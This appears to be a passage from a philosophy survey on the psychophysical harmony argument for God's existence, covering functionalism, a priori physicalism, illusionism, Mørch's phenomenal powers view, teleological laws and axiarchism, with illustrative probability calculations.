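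Astronomers could establish that the Evening Star is the Morning Star by tracking where the planet was at different times, so they did not need to choose between a goddess and a coincidence as the explanation. Nobody can track pain and F separately to see whether they are the same thing. The choice between functionalism and a designer therefore depends heavily on how probable each was beforehand, and physicalists can say that the rest of science provides a great deal of evidence for their view.

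Some identity theorists can say that God had a choice about harmony. Suppose pain is a particular pattern of nerve activity, whatever its effects. God could then have made brains in which this pattern makes people pull their hands away from hot pans. Natural selection would not favour such brains over ones in which some other pattern did the same job, so harmony would still be improbable without God. Cutter and Crummett's assumption that God cannot choose fits functionalism, but it makes their argument harder to defend than it needs to be on other forms of physicalism.

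### Other kinds of pain

Saad objects to functionalism for a different reason. He grants that the pains people actually feel might be essentially tied to avoidance, perhaps because a pain is a disposition to avoid something. But kinds of experience without such a tie also seem possible. A creature might have a kind of pain that gives it a reason to pull away without disposing it to do anything. If such kinds are possible, it is still remarkable that our world contains the kinds that fit with behavior.

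A functionalist can say that no other kinds are possible. Saad thinks this needs explaining as much as harmony did. He compares it to claiming that the constants of physics permit life because of a brute coincidence that could not have been otherwise. A referee objected that the claim about possible kinds is part of the functionalist's theory. Saad answered that a theory can include the claim that it explains something and still fail to explain it.

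His objection assumes that conceiving of something gives us some evidence that it is possible. Most functionalists already think this evidence is misleading about the mind, because they can conceive of pain without F but deny that it is possible. They could say the same about Saad's unfamiliar pains. Cutter and Crummett's version is harder for them to resist, because it does not depend on what is possible.

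### How much confidence it takes

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose someone gives theism a prior probability of 10 per cent. She thinks harmony has a 1 in 10 chance if a designer chooses how experiences go with brain states, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if nobody does. She is also 90 per cent confident that functionalism is true if God exists, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that God could choose. Then:

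P(harmony | theism) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.01009

P(harmony | naturalistic atheism) = 0.0001

Harmony is about 101 times as probable if God exists as if God does not, so her odds on theism rise from 1:9 to about 11:1, a probability of 92 per cent. If she was also 90 per cent confident of functionalism on the assumption that there is no God, her overall confidence in functionalism falls from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent.

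| Chance of functionalism if God exists | Probability of theism after harmony |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 18% |
| 99.99% | 11% |

So functionalism protects an atheist from the argument only if she is almost certain that functionalism would be true even if God existed, and few people can claim to be that certain about any theory of the mind.

Like the philosopher with the 2 per cent doubt, she can resist the argument much more easily if she thinks that harmony might follow by reasoning alone. Suppose she gives a 20 per cent chance, whether or not God exists, to a form of physicalism on which it does, and divides the other 80 per cent as before:

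P(harmony | theism) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01009 ≈ 0.208

P(harmony | naturalistic atheism) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.200

The likelihood ratio is now only 1.04, and theism stays at about 10 per cent. Lowering the 20 per cent to 1 per cent raises theism to only 18 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent raises theism to 53 per cent. Before she considers harmony, the chance that God exists, can choose the match and chooses harmony is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so a theory that guarantees harmony is a serious competitor even if its own chance of being true is only about that high.

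People who use this arithmetic to resist the argument must also accept that someone who starts out giving this form of physicalism a 1 per cent chance should end up about 90 per cent confident that it is true. Anyone who finds that absurd should reconsider either the 1 per cent or the claim that harmony is so improbable on every other view.

The calculation also assumes that this form of physicalism is equally probable with and without God. If she gave it a 20 per cent chance without God but only 1 per cent with him, harmony would be evidence *against* God, and her probability for theism would fall to about 1 per cent. But whether reasoning alone can establish the link between pain and avoidance seems to depend on what pain is and what "pain" means, and it is hard to see why God's existence would affect either.

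### If reasoning alone is enough

The form of physicalism in question is a priori, or type-A, physicalism. As Howell explains in *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze* (2015), most physicalists agree that the basic truths of physics necessitate every other truth about our world. A priori physicalists add that someone who knew the basic truths could in principle work out the rest by reasoning. A posteriori physicalists, including the functionalists in the Boulder Island example, deny this.

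The pixel world makes the a priori view attractive. Someone with a complete list of the pixels and their colours could eventually work out that they formed a face. Facts about hurricanes and hearts also seem deducible from a complete physical description, and the mind would be the only exception if facts about it were not.

A priori physicalists also ask what we are imagining when we imagine the inverted world. The critics at Naturalism Next quote Daniel Dennett's description of consciousness as "a huge complex of many different informational capacities". Suppose a cook in the inverted world burns her hand. The burn takes up all her attention, she would give almost anything to make it stop, she remembers it with dread, and she says it was the worst thing she ever felt. A dualist thinks she may have enjoyed it enormously. Dennett's followers think that once we have fully taken in these facts,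 there is nothing left for the enjoyment to be. A dualist can reply that these facts concern only the cook's brain and behavior, and that her conscious wishes and memories are inverted too. But the supposed difference is much harder to imagine when we picture all of the cook's reactions than when we picture only her hand leaving the pan.

If a priori physicalists are right, they need to explain why the inverted world seems conceivable to so many people. Jackson (2005) says that on this view, people fail to derive consciousness from physical facts because human thinking is limited, or because some conceptual impossibilities are not obvious. Geometry contains such impossibilities. For some two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. The task doesn't sound contradictory, but Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that it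 cannot be done.

A priori physicalists can also count harmony itself in their favour, as even an opponent grants. The notes to Counter Apologetics' *CA108 Psychophysical Harmony, Physicalism, & God w/ Brian Cutter* list their view, type-A materialism, as the only view of the mind that escapes William James's argument about pleasure and pain.

Naturalism Next adds that philosophers can reject the gap between physical truths and truths about experience without reducing the mind to physics. Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam both denied the gap but opposed reducing talk about minds to talk about physics. So the chance that reasoning alone rules out disharmony is larger than the chance that Dennett is right.

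The main weakness of a priori physicalism is that no one can deduce from facts about neurons that a burn hurts. Wantzel, by contrast, proved that some angles cannot be trisected with compass and straightedge. *Chalmers Again* (2019), a blog post sympathetic to Chalmers, quotes his complaint that defenders of the view often simply assert that only functions need explaining. A priori physicalists can answer that a derivation might exist even though humans aren't clever enough to find it. That is true, but they could give the same answer if no derivation existed.

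### Illusionism

A priori physicalists think that people really feel pain, and that feeling pain is being in a certain physical or functional state. Illusionists hold that experience only seems to exist. If they are right, there is no experience for the cook's brain state to match. They have only the meta-problem to solve, and natural selection can help solve it because it is about brains and behaviour.

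Keith Frankish, one of the view's main defenders, reports in *Not Disillusioned* that Dennett argues illusionism should be the default theory of consciousness. Dennett compares consciousness to stage magic. When a magician seems to saw a woman in half, sensible people look for the trick, and they would consider real magic only after every ordinary explanation had failed. Scientists have hardly begun to look for the ordinary explanation of why people think they have experiences, so on this reasoning it is premature to propose new laws of nature, let alone a God who chose them.

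Pautz doubts that illusionism removes the puzzle. If nobody has ever been conscious of red, and consciousness cannot be defined in other terms, he finds it mysterious how anyone could even mistakenly represent themselves as conscious of red. He also thinks that harmony may return in a new form. If the illusion of being in pain gives people a reason to avoid that illusion, someone will still have to explain why they do avoid it. An illusionist can deny that illusions give reasons by their nature, as identity theorists deny that experiences do, and say that the illusion matters only because people hate it.

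The most common objection is that illusionists deny the obvious. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, takes strong illusionism to be the view that there is nothing it is like, in the usual sense of the words, to feel sad or to smell lavender. She argues that we can reject this view without experiments, and that it undermines illusionists' own moral concerns. If nobody has ever felt pain in the usual sense, it is hard to explain why torture is so much worse than damage to a car. Illusionists can say that what happens in a torture victim's brain, including the desperate wish for it to stop, is bad enough. But this answer seems to leave out how the torture feels, which is why most people care about the victim's wish.

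Naturalism Next repeats the philosopher Michael Devitt's warning that defenders of a related view, eliminativism, know very well how shocking it is, and that opponents should answer them with arguments rather than horror. But the claim that the cook is in pain is not an ordinary premise that a clever argument might overturn. Pautz doubts that acquaintance makes anyone certain of their experiences, but says that he would reject illusionism even if he had only a fallible reason to believe in experiences.

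The charge is much weaker against a priori physicalists, who agree that the burn hurts. They deny only that reasoning leaves open whether an exact physical duplicate of the cook might have enjoyed it. On the figures above, an advocate of design needs to be well over 99.9 per cent sure that these physicalists are wrong. A person can reasonably be that sure that burns hurt, but it is much harder to be that sure that no amount of reasoning could connect the hurt with the pulling away. Such impossibilities can be hard to establish, and mathematicians took a long time to settle what can be constructed with a compass and ruler.

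## Special laws and the powers of experience

In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch argues that we can work out by reasoning why the hurt of a burn leads to an effort to pull away, without accepting physicalism. On her view, pain, because it feels bad, makes anyone who feels it try to avoid it. Other motives can interfere, as when a patient sits still for a dentist to prevent worse pain later, but without them the attempt must follow. No separate law links pain to avoidance, and anyone who knows how pain feels can understand why it has this effect instead of some other.

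### Pain as a cause of trying

Mørch defends this by trying to conceive of a pain that makes people pursue it or leaves them indifferent. She finds that she can't, if "makes" means that the pain drives people by a power of its own. Followers of David Hume think that causes do not really make anything happen, and that one kind of event just regularly follows another. Other philosophers think that laws of nature govern events from outside. Mørch admits that if either theory is true of pain, pain might have gone with pursuit, or had no effects at all, as epiphenomenalists believe.

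Mørch says that the connection between pain and trying to get away holds even when we think of pain only in terms of how it feels. If so, it isn't true just by definition, as it would be if "pain" simply meant whatever makes people try to get away. It also doesn't follow just from assuming that pain has some power. Billiard balls have powers too, but we can easily conceive of them passing through each other instead of colliding.

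So the argument shows at most that if pain has any power, it has the power to make people try to avoid it. To show that pain has a power, Mørch relies on general arguments, such as the argument that the regularity of nature would be an incredible coincidence if nothing made anything happen. She also offers pain as a counterexample to the claim, often made by Humeans, that nobody can conceive of one event making another happen.

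If Mørch is right, her view answers Cutter and Crummett better than functionalism does. Functionalists can't tell by reasoning alone which functional state pain is, so harmony is still improbable before observation. On Mørch's view, someone who has felt pain and accepts that it has powers can work out whether it will make them pursue or avoid pain. But the epiphenomenalist's inverted world is still conceivable on her account, so harmony can't be more certain than the claim that experiences have powers.

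### From experiences to beliefs

To extend the view beyond pain, Mørch draws on Harold Langsam, who defended a similar view in 2011. Langsam holds that experiences cause beliefs in ways we can understand from what the experiences are like, and that the belief depends on where we direct our attention. When someone attends to a lemon, her experience makes her believe that something yellow is there. With some effort, she can attend to the experience itself, which then makes her believe that she is having an experience with a certain quality. If this is right, it is not luck that beliefs fit perceptions or that people's beliefs about their experiences are true.

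Mørch uses the idea to explain why people find consciousness puzzling. Attending to an experience makes them believe in a quality that seems unlike anything they believe about physical things, and they then wonder how the two could belong to one world. She admits that this case is weaker than the case of pain. She finds it neither clearly conceivable nor clearly inconceivable that someone could attend to an experience without coming to believe in it, partly because nobody has a clear idea of what attention is and philosophers disagree about whether beliefs have any felt character.

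Chalmers suggested that a strong version of Mørch's view would remove the luck if nothing but consciousness could make people say what they say about consciousness. Mørch thinks the only way to rule out other causes is to deny that anything except experience has causal powers, which leads her to panpsychism. She argues that we can positively conceive only of the powers of experiences and have no reason to believe in any others, so everything that has effects must have experiences.

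A critic might say that panpsychism alone now provides the explanation, since if experiences underlie everything physical, they obviously underlie what people say. Mørch replies that the wrong experiences might still be responsible. If the laws were contingent, a student's remark that consciousness can't be physical might be caused by an experience she wasn't attending to, or even by her conscious belief in the premises of an argument for illusionism. Consciousness would cause her remark, but she would be justified in making it only by coincidence.

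### The gap between trying and moving

The philosopher François Kammerer objected that an explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling should cover physical or functional facts as well as how one mental state leads to another. Mørch concedes that this is a general problem for her view. The cook's pain makes her try to pull her hand away, but it is fully conceivable that she tries and her arm stays still, even if nothing interferes. Cutter and Crummett made the same distinction between pain's effects on the mind and its effects on matter.

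Natural selection can't explain why efforts cause the movements they aim at, just as it couldn't explain why pain is the feeling that causes avoidance. If the laws made efforts cause the opposite movements, the surviving animals would enjoy being burnt and try to stay in the fire, but their bodies would run away. So even if feelings and efforts always match, there could still be a mismatch between efforts and movements.

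Mørch replies briefly that the solution would probably combine her view with Russellian panpsychism, on which physical properties are relations between experiences. The movement of an arm would then consist of experiences acting on one another, and no law would be needed to connect the cook's mental effort to physical events. But her effort would still have to affect the experiences that make up her nerves in a way that moves her hand off the pan. Nobody knows what those experiences are like, so nobody can tell by reflection that her hand must move, as Mørch thinks we can for the link between pain and trying to avoid it.

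This gap between efforts and movements greatly affects the argument for a designer. Suppose an atheist gives the phenomenal powers view a 10 per cent chance of being true. If the view guaranteed that movements fit feelings, the probability of harmony without God would be at least 10 per cent, and the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10. If it guarantees only the efforts, and one in 100 equally probable ways of connecting efforts with movements is harmonious, the view adds only 0.1 percentage points to the probability of harmony, which allows a ratio of up to 1,000.

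### Laws that respond to reasons

A dualist could build the missing connection into the laws of nature. In 2019 Saad proposed a basic law that biases experiences towards causing whatever they justify. The cook's pain gives her a reason to pull her hand away, so the law makes the pain tend to cause that movement. Philosophers call such laws teleological. Saad introduced this one to explain why people judge that consciousness is hard to explain in physical terms. Their experiences justify this judgement, so the law makes people more likely to reach it, and it is no accident that consciousness helps to produce the judgement.

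The law can describe only a tendency, since people often ignore good reasons, and a paralysed cook can't move her arm however much it hurts. But it would also help interactionists with what Saad calls the neural discernment problem. A non-physical pain has to affect the nerve cells that move the arm without affecting others that are physiologically similar. A law about justified responses could identify the right cells by the responses they produce, which would avoid an endless list of cells for every occasion.

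A teleological law can explain harmony only if it is basic. Nearly everyone can accept such a law as a rough summary, because animals tend to act as their experiences give them reason to. But a summary holds only because of more basic laws and the universe's initial conditions, and Saad argues in his article on panpsychism that why these produce that pattern needs explaining just as urgently as harmony did.

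A basic law of this kind conflicts with causal closure, because it removes the coincidence only if pain makes a difference that physics would not predict. If physical causes would have moved the cook's arm anyway, the coincidence remains. Saad thinks that the evidence for closure is weaker than most philosophers suppose. Physiologists could in principle test closure by looking for nerve cells that fire when physical laws imply they should not. Until somebody finds one, accepting the law means assuming, without direct evidence, that physical predictions sometimes fail.

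### Fitting the experience to the behaviour

A teleological law can be consistent with closure if it runs from body to mind. An example in Cutter and Crummett's footnote is a law that gives each physical state the experience that best justifies what the state does. The cook's brain state moves her arm by ordinary physical means, and the law adds pain because pain best justifies the movement.

The law would have to take account of a state's causes as well as its effects, because many different combinations of belief and desire would justify the same movement, as in Goff's example of the man and his beer. Requiring the experience to fit what is in front of the man and what he has recently done would exclude some of these combinations, though perhaps not all.

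The body-to-mind version of the law accounts for some facts that are awkward for theists. A woman trapped in a fire fights to escape with all her strength. Only something like agony would justify that effort, so the law sets no limit on how bad pain can be. When damage to the insula makes a patient search desperately for relief, the law predicts severe pain even though nothing is injuring him. A good God would have had reason to prevent both kinds of pain. The cocaine users who favoured one button without noticing any difference fit the law less well, since it should have given them an experience that justified their choice.

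It is unclear, however, why either law should hold. In his article on panpsychism, Saad himself considers basic teleological laws as an explanation of harmony and finds them unsatisfactory. The known basic laws do not mention reasons, and a vast number of other psychophysical laws could have held, some of them exactly as short. For example, an experience might cause the response it gives most reason to avoid, or a physical state might produce the experience that makes least sense of its effects.

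These perverse laws reduce the probability of a harmonious law by perhaps half. The probability that some basic law mentions reasons matters more. Suppose someone puts this at 1 per cent and splits it evenly between harmonious and perverse laws, so a harmonious law has a probability of 0.5 per cent. She also gives theism a prior probability of 10 per cent and thinks God had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing harmony, so the probability that God exists and chose harmony is 1 per cent. After observing harmony, she should think God twice as probable as the law. If she instead starts out thinking that a basic law about reasons is as probable as God, she should end up thinking the law more probable.

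### Value as the source of the laws

The harmonious law is better than its perverse counterparts for the creatures that live under it. Theists say that God chose it for this reason. Axiarchists, such as John Leslie, say that its being better is enough to explain why it holds, without anyone choosing it. Cutter and Saad, in *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, describe a version with a meta-law, a law that determines which other laws hold. This meta-law might select whichever laws and initial conditions are jointly best. It would not select the buzzing law, since lives spent in a constant buzz would be worse than ours. It could also explain why the constants permit life and why the laws of physics are simple and beautiful.

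Axiarchism doesn't posit a mind, so it avoids the revenge objection that God's will and beliefs would need a harmony of their own. But accepting it means accepting that goodness can bring something about when nobody is aware of it, and many will find this harder to understand than a powerful agent. Axiarchism is also easier to refute than theism. Crummett could say that God would choose laws that were good enough, but any avoidable suffering that serves no greater good would refute a principle that selects the best possible combination.

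Thomas Nagel makes the less sweeping proposal that we need basic teleological principles, belonging to nature itself, to explain consciousness, thought and value. But a tendency that merely made conscious animals more likely to appear would not explain harmony, because, like natural selection, it would shape brains without changing the psychophysical laws. Nagel's tendency would have to favour some psychophysical laws over others, as an axiarchic meta-law does, or act through the reasons that experiences provide, as Saad's law does. Goff faces the same choice. He once thought that explanations involving value were too far from naturalism, but he now accepts much of the argument from harmony.

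Someone who accepts any of these views needs no creator to explain why burns hurt, so they all compete with theism as explanations of harmony. Axiarchism and a purposive universe still resemble theism, since on all three the universe has its laws because they are good. Saad's law is harder to classify because it makes people respond to their reasons without making the universe good overall. Saad notes that a designer could produce harmony by choosing teleological laws such as this one. He also thinks the scarcity of minds counts against a designer who values harmony, and that it counts equally against axiarchism.

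### Laws that might have applied to nothing

Every explanation so far assumes that the psychophysical laws produce some experience. In his 2026 article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Schmid asks why they produce any. He combines the problem of psychophysical harmony with a problem that Cutter and Saad raised about laws in general.

Cutter and Saad point out that a law does nothing unless the universe contains the kind of state it applies to. If a universe had laws only about charged particles but contained no charge, it would stay in its initial state forever. They call such a universe stillborn and compare it to a Go board accompanied by the rules of Monopoly. Since most conceivable pairings of laws and initial states would fail in this way, they think the match in our universe needs an explanation.

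Nobody can measure the range of possible laws and states, but Cutter and Saad argue that we can recognise a coincidence without such a measurement. If you and a friend had the same dream last night, it would be a remarkable coincidence, although nobody can count the possible dreams. They also imagine a universe that began 100 years ago, exactly as ours was then. Its libraries would have contained thousands of accounts of the Napoleonic Wars that agreed with one another, though the wars had never happened and no writer had copied another. We reject the hypothesis that our universe began this way because its initial state would contain too many coincidences. Cutter and Crummett can use the same defence, since they can't measure the range of psychophysical laws either.

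To see Schmid's problem, suppose the laws assigned pain only to things with a property called schmarge, which nothing in the universe has, and every other experience also depended on missing properties. If the physical world is causally closed, people would write the same books about consciousness, but nobody would feel anything. Schmid argues that the candidate solutions borrow from those to the two older problems, and that several of them face new difficulties. Cutter and Saad had already pointed out that dualists, who are typically committed to basic psychophysical laws, have overlooked a version of the problem.

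Some of the explanations of harmony carry over easily and some do not carry over at all.

| Explanation of harmony | Does it also explain why there is any experience? |
|---|---|
| A good God | Yes, since most valuable things require experience |
| An axiarchic meta-law | Yes, for the same reason |
| Phenomenal powers without panpsychism | No, since pain has effects only once there is pain |
| A law from mind to body | No, since it acts only on existing experiences |
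| A law from body to mind | Largely, since it applies to any state whose effects an experience could justify |

A designer from another universe with its own laws would not solve the problem. Cutter and Saad make this point about the idea that our universe is a computer simulation. The programmers' universe must already have laws that match its states, or nobody could have built the computer. If the programmers are conscious, their psychophysical laws must match too.

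The hypothesis of many universes explains why our psychophysical laws apply to something better than it explains the fit between pain and avoidance. A universe without experience contains nobody to observe it, so if the laws vary between universes, all observers will find that theirs apply to something. This explanation assumes that the inference to many universes is legitimate. Cutter and Saad add that physicists have no independent reason to believe in universes with different basic laws, and that such a multiverse would not explain why each universe has its own laws rather than another's.

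Physicalists who identify pain with a brain state have no psychophysical law that could fail to apply. But they may face the question in another form. If reasoning alone can't tell them which physical state pain is, then for all they knew before investigating, pain might have been a state that nothing is ever in.

Among the non-physicalist views, Mørch's panpsychism gives the most direct answer. If experiences underlie everything physical, there is experience wherever there is matter. Cutter and Saad think that deriving laws from the essential powers of things is the most promising way to explain the match without a designer, a meta-law or many universes, but that it still faces what they call the problem of power harmony. If the only power that Xs have is to move nearby Ys, they do nothing in a universe without Ys. Similarly, the cook's effort to pull away moves her hand only if her nerves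 and muscles have powers that respond to it in the right way.

A law's generality affects both problems. The buzzing law applies to every physical state, so it guarantees that there is experience, but the experience doesn't fit anything. A law that applies only to certain patterns in brains can produce harmony, but it does nothing in a universe where those patterns never occur. So the simple, general laws that make harmony surprising also make the existence of experience unsurprising. An advocate of design can count both facts by multiplying the likelihood ratio for there being any experience by the ratio for harmony given that there is some. If general laws are much more probable than specific ones, the ratio for experience will be small. Multiplying a ratio of 50 for harmony by Page's illustrative figure of 1.5 for experience gives only 75.
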